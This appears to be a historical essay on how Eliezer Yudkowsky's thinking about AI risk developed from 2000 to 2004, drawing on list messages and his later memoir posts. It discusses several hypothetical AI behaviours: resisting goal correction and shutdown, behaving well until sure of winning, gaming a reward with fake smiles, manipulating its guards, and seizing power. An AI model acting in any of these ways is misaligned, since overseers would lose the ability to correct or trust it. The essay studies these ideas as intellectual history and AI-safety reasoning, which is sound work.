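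Den Otter raised two better objections on 18 March. He told Yudkowsky that goals, as far as anyone knows, always depend on whoever has them, and that objective morality was wild speculation, on a par with the tooth fairy. He added that a mind with any goal at all has to stay alive to achieve it, so it will want control over its surroundings and will see other intelligent beings as places where its control is weaker. Writers on AI risk now call this instrumental convergence, the idea that minds with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Yudkowsky had already answered that a mind whose goals included letting all humans flourish would defeat its own purpose by seizing everything. That is correct, but it applies only to minds with that goal, so a great deal depended on getting the instructions right.

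On 26 March Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't reasonably put the chance that the instructions mattered below 10%. He gave the other 90% to the chance that he would "wind up looking like an idiot" for trying to control any of it. He would have been happy with that outcome, and he liked the thought that humans understood what was going on no better than Neanderthals around a campfire. But with so much at stake, he felt obliged to prepare for the 10%.

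The arithmetic supports him. Let *A* be the value of the future if objective morality exists and the AI follows it. If objective morality doesn't exist, suppose the future is worth 10 when the AI has careful instructions and 0 when it has careless ones.

Careful: 0.9 × *A* + 0.1 × 10 = 0.9*A* + 1

Careless: 0.9 × *A* + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*A*

Care is worth 1 whatever *A* is. The case Yudkowsky thought nine times as likely, that life has meaning, makes no difference, because there the AI overrides its instructions anyway. For years he had used this kind of cancellation to ignore the possibility that life had no meaning, but now it gave him a reason to plan for that possibility.

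Den Otter had also suggested that the AI might rewire itself to feel pleasure all the time. Yudkowsky replied that a mind uses its current goals to decide whether to adopt a new design, not the goals it would have afterwards. The same point counts against his 1998 argument that an AI would shed its arbitrary goals, but he didn't apply it there. He said he would choose altruism as his goal if the universe had no objective purpose, but that any objective purpose would take precedence, because altruism was "only a shadow of evolution".

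### Why an AI would want to be friendly

On 5 September a member who called himself Zero Powers asked the list why an AI would want to be friendly to people. He wrote that in the AI's place he would feel that lesser minds were exploiting him with their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that Zero Powers would feel this way because he had evolved among rivals who might cheat him. He wrote that if all top-level goals are arbitrary, "as seems to be the default scenario", the superintelligence should do what people ask. Six months earlier he had given this possibility at least 10%. Another member noticed the change and three days later corrected his own summary of Yudkowsky's views, because the design now allowed for there being no objective ethics, which he hadn't seen confirmed before.

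Hal Finney thought the idea of a system choosing its own goals was contradictory, since a choice needs some prior ranking of the options. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" But Finney's argument leaves programmers with the problem of supplying that ranking. Michael Lorrey expected an AI to learn the principles of the market and earn its freedom by helping people, and expected overseers to put down any that turned out psychopathic. Yudkowsky told him that nobody could put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", so the time to decide was before it became one. When Lorrey suggested limiting its physical abilities, Yudkowsky wrote that a single line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory would be enough, because the AI could manipulate the guards.

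By September 2000, Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence might have any goals, that people couldn't control it, and that they had to get it right the first time. He later drew frightening conclusions from these premises, but at the time he still thought that getting it right was feasible. He told Lorrey that a smart enough AI wouldn't make mistakes when reprogramming itself, and that an AI that wasn't smart enough would know it and help its programmers add safeguards. Zero Powers told Yudkowsky that this sounded like "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'". Powers was right, because an AI can be smart enough to reprogram itself and still misjudge how smart it is.

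Samantha Atkins, another member, pressed him on where the AI's first goals would come from. On 14 September she asked how anyone would know, "except too late", that the goals included something dangerous if they came from the people who built and trained the AI. She thought looking for the meaning of life was an inadequate starting goal, and she saw no need for objective morality. She told those defending Yudkowsky's design that staying alive is an arbitrary goal too, and that living things pursue it without first proving that they should.

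An hour and a half later Yudkowsky replied that he had "been convinced of one thing": he would have to put aside other work and write a web page about Friendly AI. He added that, unlike two years earlier, he believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He had already said much the same to den Otter in March, so Atkins didn't give him the idea, but she, or the fortnight's argument as a whole, persuaded him that it needed a proper explanation.

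He was confident because, he said, his own goals had stayed coherent when he changed them from searching for objective morality to planning separately for objective and subjective morality. He reasoned that an AI built on the same model should stay coherent too. On 16 September Atkins replied that Yudkowsky had all kinds of internal machinery that an AI would lack, so his own development was a poor guide to an AI's. He had used much the same argument against Zero Powers eleven days before.

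### "Somewhat cavalier"

The November admission began with a joke. On the 5th, Brian Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute, told the list that the institute's official car was a heavy BMW, in case it ever had to make a quick getaway with Yudkowsky in the back seat. Spike Jones, a friendly member of the list, asked where anybody would run to. He then made what he called a semi-serious point, that whenever he heard Eric Drexler or the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle speak, they mentioned safeguards. He asked what comparable safeguards Yudkowsky's institute had, and whether it could switch the AI off.

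Brian Atkins answered for the Institute the next morning. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky thought about safety every day and planned to make progress on it "as we go". They had no plans for an off switch, and their main aim was to reduce all possible risks before hitting the "on switch". They also knew of a competing project that had some chance of "waking up" by 2003. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) retitled the discussion and said he was already planning a session on machine intelligence as "threat or opportunity" for a retreat early the next year.

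Yudkowsky himself replied just over an hour later. He was writing a section on Friendly AI for *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long technical paper. He admitted that he "used to be somewhat cavalier about the issue", mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He wrote that he had since got over this and could now phrase everything "strictly in terms of cause and effect". Jones thanked him and compared AI research with the study of nuclear fission in the 1930s.

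This message is strong evidence about what changed his mind at this stage. He wrote it close to the events, it was mildly embarrassing, and the reason he gave fits his earlier messages. But he admitted only to having treated objective morality as the default. He didn't say that objective morality was false, or that his plan based on it was a mistake.

### Goals and the goals derived from them

The promised section grew into a book, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendliness as behavior that benefits people and doesn't harm them. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because it would fail once the AI had improved itself. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. The remaining option was to give it goals that would stay good however intelligent it became.

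The design starts from a distinction between supergoals, which an AI values for themselves, and subgoals, which it values only because it expects them to serve a supergoal. To show why this matters, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about the facts. If the AI that runs their traffic has fewer accidents as its supergoal, and predicts 100 deaths a year with everyone driving on the right and 120 with everyone driving on the left, it will send them to the right. If better data raise the estimate for the right to 130, it will send them to the left. Nobody has to reprogram it, and its supergoal stays the same. Programmers therefore don't have to foresee every situation.

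Such a system can go wrong when a subgoal damages the supergoal it is supposed to serve, which Yudkowsky called a "subgoal stomp". He thought Marvin Minsky's fears about AI amounted to this. After Yudkowsky gave a talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight gathering in 2000, Minsky suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them from interfering. In October Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Minsky hadn't got very far, and said he had "written him off unless something new pops up".

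He dismissed Minsky's example too quickly. If an AI seeks the proof only to help people, killing them is a mistake by its own standards. But if the proof is its supergoal, killing them may be a sound subgoal, and the example still works.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in the book, using a similar case in which a sceptic imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The story is alarming, Yudkowsky wrote, because everyone, including the sceptic, knows at once that the AI's action would be unfriendly. People evidently have some complicated ability to judge such things, and an AI that fully understood that ability might avoid the mistake too. But an AI could understand what people would object to and do it anyway. Its goals would also have to refer to what people meant, and much of the rest of the design was about achieving this.

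### Goals as a fallible approximation

An AI with a fixed supergoal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose its goal is to make traffic move as fast as possible, and its programmers decide that they should have asked for safety. Letting them change the goal would lead to slower traffic, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead treat its stated supergoal as its best estimate of something outside itself, the goal its programmers were trying to give it. He called this external reference semantics. What the programmers say about the goal is then evidence about it, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature.

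The AI can weigh such evidence by the ordinary rules of probability. Say it thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood its goal. Its programmers then tell it to stop. They would do this 90% of the time if it had misunderstood, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. The chance that it has misunderstood is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%.

The AI should therefore stop, because it probably has the wrong goal and continuing would serve the right one poorly. It doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, and having one could be dangerous, since a clever AI with other aims would look for ways around it.

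Programmers can also be wrong about what they want, so Yudkowsky added two more layers. With what he called shaper/anchor semantics, an AI would look for the principles behind its programmers' statements. If a programmer who cared about fairness gave it an unfair rule, it could use that concern for fairness to correct the rule. With causal validity semantics, it would examine the whole process that had produced it, including its own code, and check whether each step had done what its makers intended. It would then treat a typing error in the source code as a mistake to fix rather than a command to obey. He hoped that if a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a perfect AI built from his own book would redesign itself accordingly.

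This was an advance on his position of 1998, when he had expected any AI to correct its goals as it learned the truth. He now saw that programmers had to build in the capacity for correction. Researchers still study machines that are uncertain about their own goals. But the AI needs some rule for deciding which facts are evidence about its goals, and it will use that rule to judge every attempt to correct the rule. Suppose the programmers get the rule wrong, so that the AI counts whatever makes them smile as evidence of what they meant. Collecting more evidence will then make it more confident in the wrong goal. Once it is nearly certain, an order to stop will hardly affect it, because it will think the programmers are mistaken. It is also unclear what the AI should conclude if its makers disagree or had nothing definite in mind.

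Yudkowsky later rejected the book's account of what Friendliness is, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced it. He now disowns the whole book but has kept a version of its argument about human motives.

### Why an AI wouldn't hold a grudge

Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly expect AIs to have motives that evolution gave to humans. Someone who is hit feels an urge to hit back before working out whether it will do any good. The urge evolved because our ancestors who hit back suffered fewer attacks. An AI, having no such ancestors, would have to work out from scratch that retaliating served its goals, and it might well find that moving out of the way served them better. Yudkowsky made the same point about selfishness, beliefs biased in one's own favour and rebelling against rulers. He thought a programmer who treated an AI as a prisoner would design it badly. In September,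 he had told Zero Powers that expecting an AI to return kindness "would be anthropomorphic" too, and that programmers should be friendly because they would then tell the AI the truth.

Samantha Atkins had already written that any intelligent system might rebel if others stood in the way of its goals, whether or not it felt anything like anger. Yudkowsky replied, "Precisely." He said that if people interfered with an AI whose goal was to be friendly to them, it would remove the interference but not the people, so "of course" the Sysop would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of them. He therefore expected a capable AI to take power for practical reasons. Evolutionary psychology gave him reason to think it would not hate people, but their safety would still depend on its goals once it had that power.

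### A new problem and the old schedule

In the September message where he promised to write about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky said he could produce a complete set of instructions for the Sysop "RIGHT NOW" if he had to, with some "dangerous shortcuts" that relied temporarily on trustworthy people. Ten minutes later he wrote that he wanted to "*oversolve*" the problem of giving an AI wisdom and common sense, not merely solve it, and asked for credit for hubris.

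He did make one important change to the plan. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding, he wrote that it no longer intended to develop its AI as open source. His view of government did not change. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked regulation and relinquishment (the proposal to give up dangerous research) with minus signs, and selective support for the right projects with a plus sign. He expected any rules that Congress adopted to be unworkable, and argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make an AI Friendly. This argument is doubtful because being good at making an AI powerful doesn't make a researcher good at choosing its goals, and developers in a race can get ahead by spending less time on those goals.

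Yudkowsky's confidence is hard to reconcile with the odds he gave. In March 2000 he accepted that the chance of success might be anywhere from 10% to 70%, yet he told den Otter that if the Sysop didn't turn on people within a few hours, they would be "safe forever". He offers an explanation in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 posts. Even after he took Friendly AI into account, he writes, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure", and he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt.

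### The doubt as he remembered it

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, published on 23 September 2008, Yudkowsky describes how the change began. He recalls realizing in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". He could easily reply that if nothing is right, respecting their wishes isn't right either. But such people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that took account of their wishes, which conflicted with his belief that nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work and would presumably prefer to live. Yudkowsky didn't want to deceive him, and reflected that somebody might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years. So he began to work out a "backup" morality, expecting to fix a small flaw in a theory he thought sound.

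Yudkowsky's messages support much of this account. The backup morality is clearly the set of default goals he described in 2000, and he first presented it as a precaution. The timing is less certain. In the memoir, Atkins is already funding the Institute when Yudkowsky has the idea, which dates it to July 2000 or later, but he was describing fallback instructions to den Otter on 12 March. He may have combined two occasions.

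Yudkowsky also leaves out his opponents. In the memoir, the doubt comes to him while he is thinking alone, but he had spent months arguing with den Otter, who wanted to live whether or not life had a meaning and planned a rival project for that reason. In his message of 12 March, Yudkowsky tried to remove this kind of conflict by showing den Otter that a Sysop would give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky may well have had the thought before anyone raised it, but by the time he wrote it down, he was already arguing with someone who fitted it exactly.

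In a sequel published the next day, he says that his self of 2001 hadn't yet admitted to any important mistake. Friendly AI was a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", and it let him concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without facing the whole error at once. The first figure matches his message of 26 March 2000, but by September he was already calling arbitrary goals the default, so he changed his mind faster than he remembered. He also writes that, until then, he had assumed progress towards superintelligence held no hint of danger. In March 2000, however, he had told den Otter that there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out" and that it was better to face that risk soon.

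The sequel is more accurate about strategy. Yudkowsky says he should have stopped and rethought everything that rested on his old belief. Instead, he repeated his arguments against banning technology, dropped the open-source plan and still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. His writings from 2000 and 2001 support almost every point in this account.

### The stories people mentioned

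Yudkowsky cites no work of fiction as a reason for his change of mind, either in the messages of 2000 or in the two posts of 2008. Other people brought fiction up. In a remark that another member quoted before Yudkowsky had replied, Zero Powers named the Blight, the murderous Power in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but only to say that he wasn't afraid of an AI like that. In the November exchange about Yudkowsky's institute, Samantha Atkins vaguely remembered a story in which people started up a superintelligence in space with weapons trained on it, and said it "didn't work out so well". Jones joked about a monster and peasants with torches outside the castle, but when he wanted a serious answer he pointed to what Drexler and Merkle did in their lectures.

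When den Otter and Yudkowsky discussed *Angel*, a television series about a vampire with a conscience, each saw his own philosophy in it. Yudkowsky found the vampire's altruism realistic, while den Otter considered the conscience a handicap and preferred the ethics of ordinary vampires.

On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky listed for den Otter the prejudices he had given up, which was the closest he came to admitting that a story had influenced him. One was a preference for "a dramatic Singularity, one that would let me play the hero", which he said he had exchanged for a fast, quiet seed AI. That preference had made him keener on superintelligence rather than more afraid of it. He had probably not given it up entirely, since he still meant to write the instructions for the mind that would run the solar system.

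## How he came to expect disaster by default, 2002 to 2004

By 2001 Yudkowsky believed that programmers had to design an AI's goals, and he expected good programmers to succeed. By 2004 he thought that almost any AI able to improve itself would kill everyone. He doesn't seem to have announced this change at the time. In 2008 he described it as a sudden realization, but his messages to the SL4 list suggest that part of it came in stages, and they show fairly closely when it happened.

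### Would an AI's goals drift?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building a system called Novamente, doubted that anyone could predict what would happen to an AI's goals. When Yudkowsky asked him to explain Novamente's goal system, he replied with a rough draft about Friendly AI instead (Goertzel, 2002, *Novamente goal system*). That May he compared an AI that rewrites itself to the weather. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until nobody can forecast the outcome, so an AI that started with good goals might end up with almost any goals. Goertzel thought the question would remain guesswork until researchers could experiment on AIs about as clever as chimpanzees.

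Yudkowsky answered on 3 May 2002 that a mind makes choices and doesn't merely drift. For illustration, if each rewrite had a 1% chance of damaging the AI's goals, the goals would survive a hundred rewrites only 37% of the time. If the AI chose to check every rewrite against its goals and caught 99 errors out of 100, the goals would survive 99% of the time. But an AI that does this will protect whatever goals it has, including bad ones.

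Three days later he was still optimistic. Goertzel had suggested that an AI's basic values would be very abstract, which might make them hard to pin down. In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, Yudkowsky (2002) saw "no great difficulty" in stabilizing such a system. He thought the programmers would have to tie the abstract ideas to concrete ones and keep giving the AI feedback, which could be as simple as pressing a yes/no button.

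On 17 June a list member called Anand asked Yudkowsky about *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote that the question in science fiction and the popular press is how we know our AIs won't turn on us and kill us. He said the book happened to provide some answers to that, but its real question was how to make sure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". He argued that a small group would be acting for all of humanity, so it should use only a method it would be happy for a different group to use. The AI would start from its programmers' moral opinions and trace them back to emotions that all humans share, such as pleasure in helping others. It could then correct for the programmers' quirks.

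In the same message he set a stricter standard than he ever had before. If small flaws in the programmers could change the outcome, he wrote, then anything short of perfection in them was an existential risk. He concluded, "If you can't build something eternal and optimal, don't build something eternal." Two years earlier he had thought humanity was in no position to be picky, so he became picky while he was still fairly hopeful. The loss he had in mind was a future permanently worse than it might have been, even if nobody died.

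### Paperclips

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky referred in passing on the Extropians list to "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest known dated mention of what became the standard example of a superintelligence with a worthless goal. In the same discussion he described AIXI-tl as "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI-tl is a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that picks whatever actions it predicts will bring the most reward.

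Yudkowsky believes he wrote an earlier and fuller version of the paperclip example, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anybody who could find it. Nick Bostrom also used the example in a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden in the summer of 2003. Bostrom presumably wrote the paper some months before, so it is unclear from the record who thought of the example first.

GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains the reasoning behind the paperclip example. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it becomes more intelligent, so it has a reason to improve itself. It has no reason to change its goal, because a mind judges any new design by its current goals, as Yudkowsky had told den Otter in 2000. Like the indifferent AI he had imagined in 1998, it doesn't hate people but has a use for the matter they are made of. He has since said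 that he meant an AI whose makers had asked for something other than paperclips, but whose internal workings had settled on a goal that looks arbitrary to humans. His remark of March 2003 is too short to confirm that he meant this at the time.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought AI was dangerous mainly because of who would own it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, dated 9 May, Hibbard (2003) argued that companies would build AIs to pursue profit and governments to pursue power. He thought only a broad public movement for regulation would stop them. He also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines left words such as "good" undefined, which would let powerful organisations define them as they liked.

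Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that a company that tried to build an AI to make profits wouldn't get them, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". People who fought over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He thought that with enough computing power, people could produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, but could never make it Friendly that way. He also admitted that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them themselves.

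The two also disagreed about speed. Goertzel said on 23 May that the key division was between people who expected a hard takeoff, in which one AI rapidly improves itself past everyone else, and those who expected a soft one. In a soft takeoff, builders and regulators could notice a mistake and correct it. Yudkowsky was worried only about AIs capable of a hard takeoff, and said he might dismiss the rest as "ordinary politics". His belief that a failure would kill everyone therefore still depended on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion.

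On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would make the Singularity safer, saying nobody had ever managed it. Hibbard's answer drew on his own proposal for safe AI, which used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring more reward. Hibbard wanted to reward AIs for human happiness, which experts would train them to recognize from people's faces, voices and body language.

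Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy this goal. While the AI is weak, it behaves well because making people happy is the easiest way to get smiling faces. Once it can build things atom by atom, it can get far more smiles from the same matter by manufacturing them. He argued that an AI clever enough to foresee this would keep behaving well until it was sure of winning, and he called the result "A nice, invisible, silent kill."

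This argument was more serious than anything he had written about Friendly AI in 2001, because it means developers can't rely on testing. An AI that cares about people and an AI that wants mannequins would both pass the test, so passing gives no evidence of which kind it is.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness involves, such as family life, freedom and a worthwhile job. A baby, he argued, loves its mother at first for warmth and milk, but as it learns, it comes to love everything it knows about her. He wrote that he liked the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This reply is weak because evolution equipped babies to develop this kind of love, and nobody had equipped the AI to do so. Samantha Atkins had made a similar objection in 2000, when Yudkowsky used his own development as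 a guide to an AI's.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky returned to the question in June 2006, after Yudkowsky had used Hibbard's proposal as a cautionary example in a draft chapter. Hibbard protested that an AI could not be clever enough to rule the world yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could easily tell them apart but might still put them in the same category.

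He asked Hibbard to imagine an AI trained on fifteen items. Its programmers label three human smiles as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad. After growing up, it meets eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three tiny smiley faces. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen items into good and bad, and the training labels don't rule out any of them. Most would be bizarre, and a learning program that favors simple rules would avoid them. But "human smiles" and "things shaped like smiles" are both fairly simple rules, and both fit the training labels. Being more intelligent wouldn't help the AI work out which one its programmers had meant it to care about.

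By then Hibbard had revised his idea, proposing in a 2004 paper that the AI should keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as its reward. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill space with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard thought an AI rewarded for matching the human consensus would learn that a smiley face isn't a person, since nearly everybody agrees about that.

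Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone doesn't determine which rule an AI will follow. But in 2003 he called Hibbard's approach "invariably fatal", and he never proved that. He would have had to show that every set of training data and every learning method leads to a deadly rule. Hibbard asked several times for a general argument, but Yudkowsky replied with more examples.

### Where the danger lay in May 2004

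In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping an AI's goal fixed while it rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and finding a framework for specifying goals that doesn't "automatically wipe out the human species". He ranked the last as the hardest. He called keeping a goal fixed "relatively straightforward" in theory, so he hadn't changed his mind in two years on the question he had argued about with Goertzel. He now doubted that people knew how to specify a goal worth keeping, and a wrong goal is most dangerous in an AI that never loses it.

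He contrasted all this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". Somebody could do that just by trying things until a program starts improving itself, without understanding why it works. Faster computers make this easier every year and don't help at all with Friendliness. One of his examples was an AI that people reward by pressing a button when it pleases them, and that fills the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. He had clearly become warier of button-based feedback since May 2002, when he mentioned a yes/no button as an adequate form of feedback. That earlier button was only one part of a design in which the AI would treat each press as evidence of what its programmers meant.

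Yudkowsky stressed that a project has to succeed at every stage. If its builders had an independent 70% chance of solving each of the three problems, they would have only a 34% chance of solving all three.

The essay proposes what a Friendly AI should do. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, handing him box A doesn't really help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where these imagined wishes agreed, though a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should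 ask a programmer or shut itself down.

Nobody knows whether people's wishes would agree under those conditions. The proposal also does not address the problem Yudkowsky considered hardest, because it presupposes that the AI will pursue the goal its makers describe. He acknowledged this, comparing people who argued about what a Friendly AI should do to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before they have won.

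### The realization as he remembered it

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in three posts in autumn 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, published on 25 September, he writes that understanding the idea of an "optimization process", meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities, ended his folly. Human intelligence does this when engineers arrange metal into a working car, since almost no random arrangement of the metal would work. Natural selection also does it, but without foresight.

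Yudkowsky had compared evolution and intelligence in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper he put online in April 2002, but he treated them as opposites and as if they were the only possibilities. The third example came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. It involved a physical effect, operating across time, that forced a certain outcome and therefore everything that had to happen before it. This effect had no thoughts and hadn't evolved. With three examples, he could see what they had in common, and that none of it required a mind in the ordinary sense.

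Words such as "goal" and "mind" had encouraged Yudkowsky to expect wisdom from an AI, since people can ask whether a mind might realize that its goals are foolish. That question makes much less sense for a physical process that steers towards an outcome, which is how he now thought of AI. He saw that an AI's designers could put in any measure of success, and the AI would steer the future towards whatever scored highest. In 2001, he recalls, he hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything it reached into paperclips.

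He then reconsidered his 1997 design for an AI that was supposed to search for the meaning of life, and concluded that it would have filled the universe with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This is presumably because tools help with any goal, so an AI still looking for its real goal would keep collecting them, and would never stop if there were no such goal to find.

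*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from 30 September, describes how this changed his plans. He writes that he finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and ran the best project available. He had argued carefully for accepting the risk of a mistake, but those arguments would not have stopped the mistake from killing him. So he decided to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code, although this would lower his status among AI researchers.

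*My Bayesian Enlightenment*, from 5 October, explains the standard he adopted afterwards. He took it from *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who presents probability as a set of laws that any consistent reasoner must obey. Yudkowsky decided to accept a design only if he understood it well enough to see that nothing else would work, and not merely because it seemed like a good idea. None of his old theories came close to meeting this standard, so he threw them out.

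### Late 2002 or 2003

Yudkowsky dates the realization to "late 2002" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. MIRI's own history says he realized there was a problem between 2000 and 2003, which allows a later date. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the year.

The messages favour late 2002 as the date of the change. On 17 June 2002 he was still explaining how an AI could work its way back from its programmers' opinions to a good morality. By 11 March 2003 he was using paperclips as an example, and by 10 May he thought people might destroy the world by accident. The change therefore came between June 2002 and May 2003, probably before the middle of March. He also says he had missed the point for six years, which fits late 2002 if he was counting from his first essay in November 1996. But both figures come from the same memory, so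 they don't confirm each other.

On 9 December 2002, according to a reader who quoted the message under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations working on enhancing human intelligence. He thought they would need at least $100 million a year to get started. Humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support such projects, he wrote, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". He might have meant that the danger was growing with the speed of computers, or only that AI would arrive first. The message dates from very close to the time of the realization, but the reader couldn't tell whether he wrote it before or after.

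Another commenter remembered the change happening about a year earlier, and recalled feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. That person was probably thinking of Yudkowsky's earlier step, when he accepted that somebody had to design the goals. The new standard may also have come after the realization. Yudkowsky can't remember which came first, and on his home page he calls both 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The whole change could have happened as late as early 2003, but not in the second half of that year.

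### What changed his mind

The explanation best supported by messages from the time is his work on the design itself. On 3 May 2002 he objected to Goertzel's talk of dynamical systems by saying that the Singularity "is alive" and that an intelligence stands behind it. A year later he told Hibbard that a theory of Friendly AI had to be stated entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI, and the computations it can perform. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" because it didn't do this. He describes this shift from thinking about minds to thinking about physical processes in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. It also explains why his alarm grew as he worked, since each time he tried to replace a word like "good" with something a computer could use, he found a problem he had missed while relying on the word.

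His opponents influenced him less than they had in 2000. He never accepted Goertzel's argument about drifting goals, and the dispute with Hibbard, which made him spell out the danger in public, began after he had changed his mind. The opponent most likely to have influenced him is Emil Gilliam, who read *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and asked whether Yudkowsky's idea of AI was too close to his idea of a human being. Yudkowsky recalls answering that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would be too difficult for humans to build. Yudkowsky didn't give way, but Gilliam had identified the assumption that Yudkowsky says he abandoned a few months later.

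Evolutionary psychology had reassured him in 2001, when he used it to argue that an AI wouldn't feel resentment. But if resentment comes from human evolution, so does kindness, and an AI would lack both unless somebody put them in. In the June 2002 message he already has a premise for this later view, since he traces morality to emotions that all humans share, which he calls "panhuman chunks of brainware". But he hasn't yet drawn the conclusion. He presents these emotions as something the AI can discover and learn from, and doesn't ask why an AI without them would care to.

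The role of the study of probability is less clear. He had reasoned like a Bayesian for years, as he shows with a puzzle about a mathematician who has two children and mentions that at least one is a boy. The usual answer is that both are boys with probability 1/3, since three of the four equally likely pairs include a boy. Yudkowsky said 1/2, because a parent with one of each might just as well have mentioned the girl. This kind of reasoning didn't make him afraid of AI, since *Creating Friendly AI*, an optimistic book, already relied on it, as Hibbard complained.

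Jaynes is a better candidate, because he changed Yudkowsky's standard of proof. The message of 10 May 2003 compares non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. It links to Jaynes's book and to Yudkowsky's own introduction to the subject, *An intuitive explanation of Bayes' theorem*. Yudkowsky had therefore read at least some Jaynes by then, but the message doesn't connect this reading with the danger of AI.

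There is less evidence that research on cognitive bias contributed to his fears. Gilliam gave Yudkowsky *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a book of research on errors in judgement, because he was tired of hearing Yudkowsky joke that nothing worth reading was offline. In a comment under *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Gilliam dates his annoyance to 2002 or 2003. Yudkowsky says the book showed him how much he had been missing, but no message from the time links it to his fears.

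A stricter standard of proof explains why he stopped planning to build an AI, but not why he expected disaster, since a lack of proof that an AI is safe doesn't show that it would be dangerous. He also needed the premise he calls "the smallness of the target in the search space", meaning that very few of the goals an AI might have are good for people. Even this isn't enough, because programmers don't pick goals at random and could succeed in giving an AI one of the good ones. Much of the later debate has been about how reliably they can do so. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and hadn't found a clear logical argument for expecting disaster, so he had to construct one himself in order to answer it.

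Yudkowsky also remembers seeing other researchers repeat his mistake. When he asked people who planned to build AI how they would make it Friendly, they often invented an answer on the spot, and no two answers agreed. He tried to argue with them. The Hibbard messages are good evidence that such encounters alarmed him, since he wrote that anyone trying to build an AI to make profits was "a threat". But he wrote those messages after the change, and in the 2008 posts he describes recognizing the mistake in others largely because he had just recognized it in himself. His rivals are therefore probably a better explanation for his continued warnings than for his initial fear.

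Fiction appears twice in the 2008 posts, once as the unfinished story and once as advice from Ursula Le Guin's fantasy novel *The Farthest Shore* to do only what you have to do and "cannot do in any other way". He says the passage flashed through his mind when he decided to stop. Le Guin gave him a memorable wording of a standard he had learned from Jaynes, and he could have adopted it without her words.

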